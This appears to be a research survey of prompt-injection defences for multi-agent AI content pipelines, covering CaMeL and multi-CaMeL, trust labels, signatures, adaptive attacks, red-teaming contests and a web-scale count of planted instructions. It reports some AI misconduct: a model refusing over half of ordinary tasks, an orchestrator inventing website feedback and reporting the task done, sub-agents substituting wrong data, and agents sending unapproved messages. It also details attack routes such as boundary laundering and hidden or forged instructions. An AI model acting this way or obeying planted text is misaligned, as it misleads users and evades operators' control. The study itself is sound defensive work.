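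In practice the limit is loose. The typical ReplanInject run used 19–26 bits for answers and 5–10 for feedback, and even 24 bits would allow about 17 million (2²⁴) courses of action. The experiments did not enforce a cap, so the security results come from hiding the text, checking each action against a policy and asking the user. *Trident* completed 54–74% of tasks under attack with four models and asked for approval about once per run. No attack succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. If the user approved everything, 3–5% of attacks succeeded, rising to 14–28% on tasks whose only instruction was to follow a document's instructions.

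A research pipeline could avoid many approvals by enforcing labels only on publishing and sending, but planted documents could then distort the research by influencing its searches. CapLite already divides the work roughly this way, since its reading component can choose new lookups after seeing a page. With searches exempt, the agent could follow leads freely, and a forum comment still could not add an email or redirect the finished guide. However, Pan and colleagues found that most of the damage from planted documents came through the subtasks those documents led the agent to pursue, and this policy would allow all of those subtasks.

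Controlling searches more tightly would not establish whether the resulting text is true. *Trident* states that it does not judge the truth of content and does not stop a misleading summary that triggers no action. The quarantined model can accurately report that the thread cites a 99% result, whether or not that result is true. The program will keep the claim labeled as untrusted through to the draft, then publish the draft because the policy accepts untrusted text in the body.

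Flow rules could keep the false figure out of the ranking if the operator decided in advance which sources may supply figures. The operator might trust a certification body's register, have a program rank the filters by the register's lead results, and reject any ranking that depends on an untrusted value. The Tarnwell comment could then appear in the text but not affect the order. This works only for questions that a trusted source already answers, and it gives attackers a reason to target the register. Chang and colleagues note that an attacker who can alter a trusted source may evade restrictions that apply only to untrusted ones.

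## What happens to trust labels when agents hand work on

CaMeL, like most of the systems in the previous section, protects one agent at a time. An AI content pipeline has at least three components, and each hand-off turns one component's output into another's input. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) proves that a system can be insecure even if every agent in it is secure alone, and demonstrates this with an attack.

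### An attack on three secure agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues studied systems arranged as a tree, in which an agent calls the agents below it as tools. They write such a system as M = (A, H, T), where A is the set of agents, H is the tree showing which agent may call which, and T is the set of tools. The human user speaks only to the top agent, and every other agent treats the agent that called it as its user.

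A control-flow plan is a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools run and in what order for any results the tools might return. An agent, or a whole tree of agents, has control-flow integrity if it never departs from a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Tool results can select among the plan's existing branches but cannot add new ones.

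CaMeL gives a single agent this property by writing the plan before any outside text arrives. The demonstration used three CaMeL agents running on GPT-5.2. An orchestrator took the user's request, a second agent could query a database of job applicants, and a third could send emails and Slack messages. The user asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

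The database agent and the orchestrator behaved exactly as they did in a run without the planted text, because their planning models never received it. The orchestrator's program then inserted the summary, including the planted instruction, into a sentence asking the notification agent to send the summary to Julie. The notification agent's planner treated the whole sentence as its user's request and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues use the term *boundary laundering* for the way untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to the next.

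CaMeL's policies were switched off in this test, but a policy on email recipients might not have helped. The notification agent's planner wrote the attacker's address into its program as if the user had supplied it, so the address would probably have counted as trusted.

Securing each agent separately does stop some attacks. In another set-up, an attacker plants public data to make a database agent read a private table. All five attempts failed when every agent ran CaMeL, because this attack has to add a step to the plan of the same agent that reads the planted data.

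### The assumptions behind the proof

The proof assumes two things about what users can ask for. First, for any tool an agent has, some request will make the agent use that tool and return the result. Second, for any two tools, some request will make the agent use one and then use the result to build its call to the other. The two tools may be the same, and another agent counts as a tool.

A multi-agent system lacks control-flow integrity if any of its agents has a tool that returns untrusted data, because some requests will lead an agent to plan from that data. If the agent with the tool has another agent below it, a request can make it read the data and then write the lower agent's instructions based on what it read. If it has an agent above it, a request can make the upper agent ask for the data and then send a second instruction based on the answer.

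The assumptions describe ordinary delegation, so few useful systems are exempt from the result. But the proof shows only that a vulnerable request exists, not how often users make such requests or how often an attack on them would work. Research agents routinely receive new instructions written from untrusted text, as when a coordinator reads about a laboratory test and sends the agent back to look for it.

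### Notes and drafts pasted into prompts

Suppose a coordinating program in the water-filter pipeline pastes the research notes into the generator's prompt and asks for a buyer's guide. If the notes quote the forum comment with the planted instruction, the generator receives that comment as part of its user's message. OpenAI trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy in which a user's message outranks a tool's output. Pasting therefore raises the comment from the lowest rank to the user's rank, although nobody has decided to trust it.

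The attacker's gain depends on the generator's tools. A generator that can fetch images or save files could add a tool call, as the notification agent did. One that can only write text has no tool calls to add, so it keeps control-flow integrity even if the planted instruction determines the ranking.

The judge has the same problem if the program pastes the draft below the rubric in one message. Any instruction quoted in the draft then has the same authority as the rubric. The risk is greatest if the judge can also use the publishing tool, because it could follow an instruction in the draft to publish to a different page.

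### A separate channel for untrusted values

As a remedy, Peters-Gill and colleagues propose *multi-CaMeL*, which splits every call between agents into a message containing the instruction and a set of named variables containing any values that came from tools. The receiving agent's planner reads the message but handles the variables by name without seeing their contents, as in Willison's two-model pattern.

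The interpreter enforces the split by refusing any call whose message depends on a tool's output. It also keeps each variable's labels attached as the variable passes to the next agent, so even after several hand-offs a policy can still check where the value came from. Each agent's plan then depends only on trusted text, and the lower agents' plans fit into the upper agent's plan to form one plan for the whole tree.

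In the water-filter pipeline, the message to the generator would ask for a guide ranked by lead removal, and the notes would be passed as a variable. The message to the judge would contain the rubric, and the draft would be passed as a variable. The planted instruction could no longer add a step at either hand-off, but it could still influence the quarantined model that writes the guide or the one that returns the verdict. The claim that Tarnwell removes 99% of lead would also pass through, labelled as untrusted.

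Revision is harder to fit into this design. When a judge returns a rejected draft with comments, the comments derive from untrusted text, so the generator has to treat them as data. It can let a quarantined model revise the wording in response, but it can run a new search to address a comment only if its plan already allowed for one.

### Tests of the protocol

To measure the effect, the researchers built MultiAgentDojo, which divides the tools in each of AgentDojo's four work settings among two to four specialised agents under an orchestrator. In each configuration, five models each faced 949 attacks and attempted 97 tasks without an attack. Each cell below gives the result with no CaMeL, then with CaMeL on each agent separately, then with multi-CaMeL.

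| Model | Attack success | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% / 0% / 0% | 69.1% / 53.6% / 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% / 0% / 0% | 86.6% / 73.2% / 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% / 0.5% / 0% | 78.4% / 38.1% / 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% / 0.4% / 0% | 76.3% / 42.3% / 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% / 0% / 0% | 27.8% / 13.4% / 7.2% |

On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent secured separately and 0.0% with the protocol. The 0.2% represents about nine successful attacks out of 4,745, all of them cases of boundary laundering. It is weak evidence that securing each agent separately is enough, because the benchmark's attacks come from AgentDojo, which tests single agents, and were not designed to target hand-offs. In the job-applicant demonstration, the researchers placed the text where the orchestrator would copy it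 into a request. A content pipeline that pastes notes into prompts copies outside text this way on every run, so its exposure is closer to the demonstration than to the benchmark average.

The strongest models lost the least utility. GPT-5.5's completion rate was about 21 percentage points lower with the protocol than without any CaMeL, while GPT-4.1's was about 54 points lower. Claude Fable 5 refused more than half of the ordinary tasks, perhaps because they resemble a security test. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%. The trend was less consistent on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, where GPT-5.5 lost 8 points and Claude Fable 5 lost about 20. CaMeL itself caused most of the loss, and the protocol usually added a smaller amount.

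Nearly all the successful attacks were against GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also lost the most utility under the protection. GPT-5.5 lost less utility, but the protection made no measurable difference to its security because no attack had succeeded against it without the protection. The researchers caution that attacks designed for GPT-5.5 might do better.

A task can also count as completed when the work is poor. In one MultiAgentDojo run, the user asked for feedback on two people's websites. The orchestrator's planner could not read the pages, so it wrote praise for their design and content into the program before the program fetched either site. The attack failed and the researchers describe the task as completed, but the feedback was invented. In AssetOpsBench, a sub-agent that lacked data for the requested machine or period sometimes returned data for a similar one, and the orchestrator,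 whose plan was already fixed, used it. A research agent that returned chlorine results instead of lead results could mislead a pipeline in the same way.

The guarantee covers only agents arranged in a tree. If agents share a memory, message each other freely or work in loops, there may be no clear point at which to separate instructions from data. The current software also inherits the gap that Garby and colleagues found in how CaMeL labels branches that do not run, and branch steering remains possible.

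### When models carry the labels

In multi-CaMeL, ordinary code carries the labels. A design that is easier to build has each model copy the labels along with the text. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) measured how reliably models do this when nobody is attacking them. The experiment passed claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts through five small open-weight models in turn. Each model received the claim with its support status, source, evidence and history, and had to return all of these correctly.

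When the same model handled all five stages, 84% to 94% of records were complete at each stage. In a chain of five different models, four each returned complete records at least 99.6% of the time, while Mistral 7B did so 64.6% of the time. If losses at different stages were independent, about 60% of records in the same-model chains would be complete at every stage.

The records appeared to keep the claims stable. In the mixed chain, 31% of claims still had their original meaning after five stages without records, compared with 96% with them. A false claim counts as stable if it is copied faithfully. The models with records also returned a structured form instead of a free summary, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the form from that of the labels.

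*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) explains that trust labels are easy to lose because models paraphrase, combine and rewrite what they receive.

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to label the risks in the original request and a program to copy those labels across every message and delegated task. Before any irreversible action, the program checks the whole path that led to it. Over four benchmarks, this cut the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%. On the only benchmark of the four that tests prompt injection, the rate fell from 71.8% to 11.8%. The later checks cannot catch a risk that the model fails to label at the start.

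### What a signature proves

Many proposals for multi-agent security have agents sign their messages. As with Content Credentials, a valid signature shows that someone with the key sent the message and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the content is safe. If a forum comment misleads the research agent, the agent will still put a valid signature on its misleading notes.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested signing in a six-agent system that analyses financial documents. Each message carried a signature and a record of the agents that contributed to it. Attacks through messages between agents fell from 31% to 2.8%, but attacks through tool output, such as retrieved documents, stayed at 43%, so signing does not protect a pipeline when it first reads the web.

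Even the 2.8% figure is hard to interpret. In one of the attacks it covers, a compromised agent puts instructions in its own output, which it would normally sign. The researchers attribute the improvement to attackers' inability to forge signatures, but that does not explain why this attack would fail. A filter at every agent's boundary did more against poisoned tool output, reducing attack success to 9.5%, though it was tested on a fixed set of attacks.

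A second limit is that separate signatures reveal impersonation and tampering but not how one agent's task led to the next. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) points this out and describes a protocol that links each task cryptographically to the one before it, so that an auditor can reconstruct the chain. The chain could show that the forum thread came before the search for the laboratory, but not whether the laboratory exists.

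In *PCM*, Ghosh (2026) tested what happens when the sender itself is unreliable. The benchmark contains 712 false messages, such as a claim that a test passed when it had failed. A recipient that checked only the signature accepted 643 of them. Under Ghosh's protocol, a separate service that the sending agent cannot control logs the agent's tool calls, and each message carries the log entries that support its claims. The recipient marks a claim as unproven if only the agent's word supports it. This recipient accepted 10 false messages, all of which cited real events that later events had undone, such as a test that passed before someone changed the code.

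These proofs cover only events inside the system. In the water-filter pipeline, the research agent could prove that it had contacted the forum's website, which would expose an agent that pretended to check a source. But the pipeline's log could not prove that a laboratory had tested Tarnwell.

### A misled reviewer and a blocked action

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, combined signatures with a check on what the signed message permits. Their pipeline has a supervisor, a researcher, a validator that approves or rejects proposed actions, and an executor that carries out approved ones on a sandboxed email database. The executor requires a signed token that is valid once and only for the current task. A separate program then checks the action against a written policy without reading any retrieved text.

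The researchers tried two attacks on 60 tasks, 24 of which were unsafe. In one, they replaced the validator with a compromised routine that approved everything and held the signing key. In the other, the researcher agent retrieved a document containing a forged approval. They measured compromise at the validator separately from its consequences, using the *judgment bypass rate*:

(attacked unsafe tasks in which the validator's review was skipped or overridden) ÷ (all attacked unsafe tasks).

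| Attack | Token and policy check | Unsafe actions carried out | Judgment bypass rate | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised validator | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Compromised validator | On | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forged approval in a document | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Forged approval in a document | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

With a compromised validator, the bypass rate is 100% by design. It stayed at 100% even when unsafe actions fell to zero, so an operator who counted only completed attacks would not have noticed that the validator had failed. When the researchers tested the components separately, the policy check alone stopped every attack, but the token alone stopped none because the attacker held the key and could sign a valid one. The token might still stop an attacker without the key, but the researchers did not test that case.

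The policy's perfect score mainly shows that the program enforced the rules it received. The researchers derived one version of the policy directly from the labels used to grade the tasks. They wrote another version without using the labels, and it matched the labels on all 60 tasks, but they had also written the tasks.

The forged approval never led to an unsafe action, but the validator treated it as a warning sign and rejected about half of the safe tasks. The small difference between the two rows could be due to chance. An attacker could forge approvals to keep legitimate guides from being published. When another model removed claims of prior approval before the validator read them, the share of tasks wrongly blocked fell from 49.1% to 7.4%, but the bypass rate rose from zero to 4.2%. The policy check still stopped every unsafe action.

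In the water-filter pipeline, the validator corresponds to the judge and the executor to the publishing tool. A policy check could confirm that the guide goes to the page the editor named, but it could not distinguish a guide that deserved approval from one that a hijacked judge approved, because publishing either is the same permitted action.

Policies also depend on the permissions an operator grants at the start. *DelegateGuard* (2026) notes that labels on data do not track who holds delegated authority or whether a sub-agent has received more authority than its parent had. In its tests, none of 45 attacks succeeded under a minimal grant, but 30 succeeded when the grant included one outside address added for convenience.

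### Text hidden in images

Content can also lack a trust label before the first hand-off if a pipeline labels only text. An image can hold an instruction that a text filter cannot read until a tool extracts it. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) studied logos in email signatures that carried such instructions. Once one agent had extracted the text, the others treated it as ordinary output from another agent.

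Their defence, *decode-time provenance binding*, attaches a signed untrusted label when a tool extracts the text. The software layer that handles every tool call also keeps its own ledger of the untrusted text that has entered each agent's context, and updates it when one agent messages another. Before a sensitive action, such as sending an email, the layer checks this ledger instead of relying on the label the agent presents.

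All 24 hidden instructions succeeded without a defence, 15 succeeded against a keyword filter and none succeeded against the binding. Simpler label tracking also stopped all 24, so the tests that removed individual components are more informative. The full design stopped two attacks that worked when a component was missing. A dishonest agent could forge a trusted label and pass it to another system without the signature, or reuse a genuine trusted label from an unrelated, harmless call without the ledger.

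These results support the mechanism but are weak evidence of how well it would work in practice. The zero result follows almost directly from a rule that blocks every sensitive action once extracted text enters the context. The defence fails if the operator forgets to register an extraction tool, or if an agent paraphrases the text through a channel the layer does not monitor. The utility evidence covers three legitimate tasks. One of them, a payment that used a number read from an invoice, went through only after an authorised exception for that number.

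Yocam and colleagues also state that the defence protects actions but not the text of a summary. If someone had posted a picture of a fake laboratory certificate in the forum thread, the binding could stop its text from triggering an email. If applied strictly, the binding would also stop the pipeline from publishing any guide after reading the picture. An exception that allowed the guide would also let the pipeline publish the false figure.

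### Labels from another organisation

The website might buy its research from an outside supplier, whose agent returns notes with a trust score. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that a score on its own is worse than none if the recipient simply believes it, because it reflects the supplier's standards and the recipient cannot see what the score summarises. A supplier that collects customer opinions might reasonably give the forum thread a high score, but a pipeline that ranks filters by certified results would give the Tarnwell comment too much weight if it accepted that score.

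An operator also cannot assume that bought-in software supports such labels. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found eight papers on trust and data labelling, but none of the 21 production agent systems they examined in April 2026 offered users this feature. They suggest that labels require users to think about the origin of data in unfamiliar ways. An operator could instead assign the labels with its own program and require the supplier to send the source text and a record of each search.

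## Adversarial tests and public competitions

The paid attacks on GPT-5-Mini suggested that a model can pass a fixed test and still fail against people who adapt their attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. Developers often use known attacks to design or train a defence, so a good score on similar attacks may show only that the defence has learned those examples. Researchers who generate new attacks automatically often run a general-purpose algorithm without adjusting it to the defence.

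An adaptive test replaces the fixed list with a loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores how close each came to the goal, and uses the best ones to propose the next batch. The attacker can be a search program, a language model that learns from its failures, or a person. Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on the attacker's computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, however much computing it took. A defence fails by this standard even if beating it takes a day of computing, though such a defence might still deter someone who only wants to promote a water filter on a forum.

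### Twelve defences under stronger attack

Nasr and colleagues retested 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of them. The table covers the ten prompt-injection defences.

| Class of defence | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|
| Prompting: mark the text or repeat the task | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95% |
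| Training on examples of attacks | StruQ: every case tested; Meta-SecAlign: 96% |
| Filtering with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
| Secret checks that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel: every case tested; MELON: 76–95% |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the prompting defences and 2% against Meta-SecAlign. Attacks on MELON succeeded less often when the attacker knew nothing about the defence than when the attacker knew exactly how it worked, but secrecy gave MELON only modest protection.

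The experimenters chose the attack they expected to work best on each defence and mostly kept that defence's original test tasks, so the figures cannot be used to rank the defences. The attack on the filters also received the detector's confidence score after every attempt, which an attacker posting on a forum would not see. The spotlighting they describe uses delimiters, which is its weakest version. None of the 12 defences enforces labels in ordinary program code the way CaMeL does, so the results provide little evidence about that approach.

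Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a subset of scenarios, the participants together beat every defence, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The researchers still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

They also argue that training against attacks works only if the attacks keep changing during training. OpenAI has adopted this approach with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that tries a prompt, observes the response and revises the prompt. According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a test of direct prompt injection.

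### The 2026 competition

The security company Gray Swan ran a larger contest with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. The 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. Each scenario had an ordinary user request, a harmful action for the attacker to trigger, and one place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as a product review. Participants saw the conversation up to that point and the exact action they had to cause. After seeing the agent's response, they could revise the attack or submit it for scoring.

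In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if it triggered the action and the agent's final reply gave the user no sign that anything was wrong. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply. Dziemian and colleagues added the second condition because users tend to read only the final reply, not the long log of tool calls. A generator that receives a research agent's notes without its log is in much the same position.

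Counting harmful actions alone, without the check on the reply, would have roughly doubled the success rate against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and quadrupled the rate against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. About 16% of attempts made Gemini carry out the harmful action, and about 53% of those also passed the check, which gives the published rate of 8.5%, the highest in the contest. Claude had the lowest rate, 0.5%, and about 24% of the attempts that made it carry out the action also passed the check.

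The success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for scoring and succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues use attempts, which counts any success that nobody submitted as a failure. Using submissions would overstate the risk, because participants saw the agent's response before deciding what to submit.

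Every model failed at least once. Attacks succeeded slightly less often against more capable models, but the correlation was weak (−0.31) and could be due to chance. The developer mattered more, with Claude and GPT models generally doing better than the rest. An operator therefore can't infer a model's resistance to injection from its scores on other benchmarks.

### Attacks that carry over to other models

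After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also highlights that attacks tend to transfer from stronger models to weaker ones but not the reverse.

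The pattern weakens the case for protecting a pipeline by using a different model for each component. A planted text that works against the strongest of three models has a good chance of working against the other two. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. But many attacks failed when the researchers reran them on the same model they had worked on before.

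*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier contest that collected 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. More than 60,000 of the attacks, about 3.3%, made an agent violate its operator's policies. That rate is close to the 2026 figure, but this doesn't show that security stayed the same, because the two contests used different models and goals, and the 2026 contest added the concealment rule.

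### What the contests reward

The 2026 contest's $40,000 prize pool gave participants a reason to pursue whatever the scoring counted. In 39 of the 41 scenarios, success required a harmful action, while the other two depended only on the agent's reply. Nearly all of the contest therefore excluded failures that involve no misused tool, such as a buyer's guide that ranks Tarnwell first because of a false laboratory result. The contest also tested planted instructions, so its results do not show how often agents believe planted claims.

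A few skilled participants had a large influence on the results. In each of the four families of attacks that transferred most widely, one participant supplied every example. The number of such families found might have been higher with more participants of that skill, or zero with fewer.

Other conditions favoured the attacker. Real attackers rarely see the user's conversation or know which tool call they need, and they have to get their text in front of the agent themselves, which the contest did for participants. Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for a single turn. The contest did not cover attacks over several turns, and most of the models ran without their extended reasoning mode. Kimi K2, which the researchers later tested with the mode on and off, resisted more attacks with it on.

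### When attempts are cheap

An attacker can usually try again after a failure, so a 1% success rate per attempt understates the chance of eventual success. If attempts are independent, 100 of them have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and 69 are enough for an even chance.

In a content pipeline, the attacker may not have to write 100 texts, because every run that reads the forum thread gives the same planted comment another chance to work. If the water-filter website and its competitors produced 100 guides from that thread, and the comment had an independent 1% chance of hijacking each one, it would hijack one guide on average. Because the guides are public, the attacker can also check them and edit the comment.

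However, attempts are often not independent. An attacker might make 100 attempts at each of 100 scenarios, with an average success rate of 1%. If every scenario has a 1% rate, the attacker will break about 63 of them. If attacks always succeed in one scenario and never in the other 99, the attacker will break only one. For a given average rate, the attacker breaks the most scenarios when attempts are independent and rates are equal, unless attackers improve as they go.

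The contest results for Claude Opus 4.5 fall between these extremes. Participants made about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario if they spread their effort evenly. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 80% of the scenarios. They broke 13, or 35%, so the model's weaknesses were concentrated in some scenarios. An operator would learn more from the number of scenarios broken after many attempts than from the average success rate alone.

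### Figures from the developers

Some developers now publish results for repeated attempts in their *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models. The table draws on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and on press reports of Anthropic's cards, from The Decoder for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 and from VentureBeat for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
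|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, safeguards on | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, safeguards off | Agent operating a screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, safeguards off | Agent operating a screen | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, safeguards on | Agent operating a screen | 200 | 57.1% |

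OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models did much better than their predecessors. The results do not establish which company's models are safer, because Gray Swan updates its collection of attacks and the companies may have used different versions of it or different safeguards. OpenAI's test used 1,810 attacks from contests held in the first months of 2026. Both companies have since released still newer models, which OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describe. The contest's transfer test allows a rougher comparison of Google's models, with the curated attacks succeeding 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

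Claude Opus 4.6's vulnerability depended heavily on the setting. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. When the agent operated a screen, safeguards cut the success rate after 200 attempts by about 21 points but left it above 50%. The attempts were far from independent. At 17.8% per attempt, eight independent attempts would have been enough to reach 79%.

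A persistent attacker may succeed even when the measured attack success rate is very low. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, cites a rate of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 on coding tasks, from a test with an adaptive attacker and 200 attempts per scenario. If that is the share of single attempts that succeeded, 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time. No attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, but if those were a random sample, attacks could still plausibly succeed in up to about 2.3% of such scenarios.

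GPT-6 Astra did better on OpenAI's internal test than on Gray Swan's. In the internal test, it resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks per query, up from 96.23% before. But those attacks came from GPT-Red, which OpenAI also trained the model against, so Gray Swan's attacks better indicate how the model handles attackers it has not trained against.

### The argument that agents will stay vulnerable

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection, as The Decoder notes. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives a theoretical reason, based on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, *contextual integrity*. In this theory, whether sharing information is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, whose information it is, what kind it is and the conditions under which it may be shared. The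 paper applies the same test to an agent's actions. An attacker can then succeed by making a forbidden action look appropriate, without writing anything that resembles an attack.

Suppose an agent handles travel refunds and receives an email stating that the department head has approved one. In one possible world the approval is real, and in another the sender made it up. If the agent cannot check, it has the same information in both worlds and must pay with the same probability, p. Then

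chance of refusing the real refund + chance of paying the false one = (1 − p) + p = 1.

A more cautious agent lowers p and pays fewer false claims, but it also refuses more genuine ones. Training cannot bring both errors to zero, because the agent lacks the information needed to tell genuine claims from false ones.

The best reply is to give the agent that information. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof does not show that such indistinguishable pairs always exist, because this depends on what the agent can verify. The agent could ask the department head, check a signed approval or look in the company's records. An operator can also reserve unverifiable cases for a person, or give the agent no power to make payments. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian answer that attackers can invent an unlimited range of situations, while each check covers only some of them. That is a good argument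 against a fully autonomous agent with broad powers, but a much weaker one against an agent with a narrow job, where an operator can list the few facts that matter and arrange a check for each.

Their experiments support a weaker conclusion than the proof. An attacking model wrote emails designed to make Claude Sonnet 4.6 send a reply that the user had not authorised, and revised them up to 15 times in each of three tries. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unoptimised emails. The emails also worked on three other models 63–93% of the time. But Sonnet had the information it needed to refuse, because it was given the user's real request, which contained no permission to reply. A program that kept the request separate from the emails could have blocked every unauthorised reply, though it would also have blocked replies that someone had genuinely authorised by email,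 as the proof predicts.

Clearer instructions reduced unapproved messages in another experiment, which involved no attacker. Each email thread combined a task the agent was allowed to do with an unapproved request to write to an outsider. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Some failures that look like technical limitations therefore happen because users don't state the limits of a task.

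The Tarnwell comment fits the argument closely, because an honest customer who had read a real laboratory report could have written the same words. If the research agent can find no trace of the laboratory, it cannot tell an honest comment from a planted one. Unlike the refund agent, the generator can write that a forum user reports a 99% result and that no published test confirms it, which is accurate whether the comment is honest or planted. In the ranking, however, the pipeline must either count the figure towards Tarnwell's place or ignore it.

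## Measurements, incidents and advice from deployed systems

Researchers and contest participants wrote almost all the attacks described so far, but other people have also planted instructions on public websites for their own reasons. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched for such instructions at 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, separate websites).

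### Planted instructions on the public web

The addresses came from about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Khodayari and colleagues compiled 3,963 search phrases by collecting phrases from published attacks and generating variants. Tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases, so two reviewers checked the matches, labelling similar ones together. In Common Crawl, 20,350 pages matched, and 9,676 of them contained an instruction aimed at an AI system. If a pipeline had dropped every matching page, more than half of the pages it dropped would have contained no such instruction.

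The 9,676 pages were on 285 hosts, which is about eight pages per million and one host in 87,000. The study's total of 15,387 injections includes 3,312 from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. The researchers searched these services directly for the phrases, so those cases help to describe planted instructions but not to estimate how common they are.

Most of the injections were copies. The researchers grouped them into 363 templates, and 54 of these accounted for 95% of cases. The most common template, an instruction to produce random numbers instead of the requested work, appeared 3,504 times on 373 hosts. Some of the repetition comes from single websites that put the same text on every page, and four of the ten most common templates each appeared on only one host. The number of injections therefore greatly overstates the number of people writing them.

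The table shows what the authors of the injections seem to have wanted. Some injections count under more than one purpose.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Keep AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the model's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
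| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

In Common Crawl, website operators placed 80.6% of the injections on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in material that others supplied to a platform, such as job advertisements. Only 1.8%, or 220 injections on 127 pages, were in comments and similar user contributions. The planted instruction in the water-filter example belongs to this smallest group. The typical author was a website owner who wanted to obstruct automated visitors, not influence what a research agent would write about a product.

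About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers do not display. Just over half of all injections were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends ahead of a page. Others were in code comments or data meant for search engines. Many of the remaining injections were hidden with tiny type, matching colours or overlapping elements, which brought the hidden share to about 87%. Khodayari and colleagues suggest treating invisibility as a warning sign. A page-fetching tool that passes on only the article's text would discard the headers before they reached a model.

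Many injections had been in place for a long time. Among pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained one then. Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites, so an agent that reads mainly well-known sites should encounter fewer of them.

### What a keyword search misses

These counts are a minimum. A search for known phrases misses unusual wording, disguised text, instructions in images and most instructions in languages other than English. It also misses pages that a server shows only to AI agents, because Common Crawl's crawler would receive the ordinary version. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the injections included a command for the model to abandon its task. That figure is partly a result of the search method, because many of the search phrases were versions of that command.

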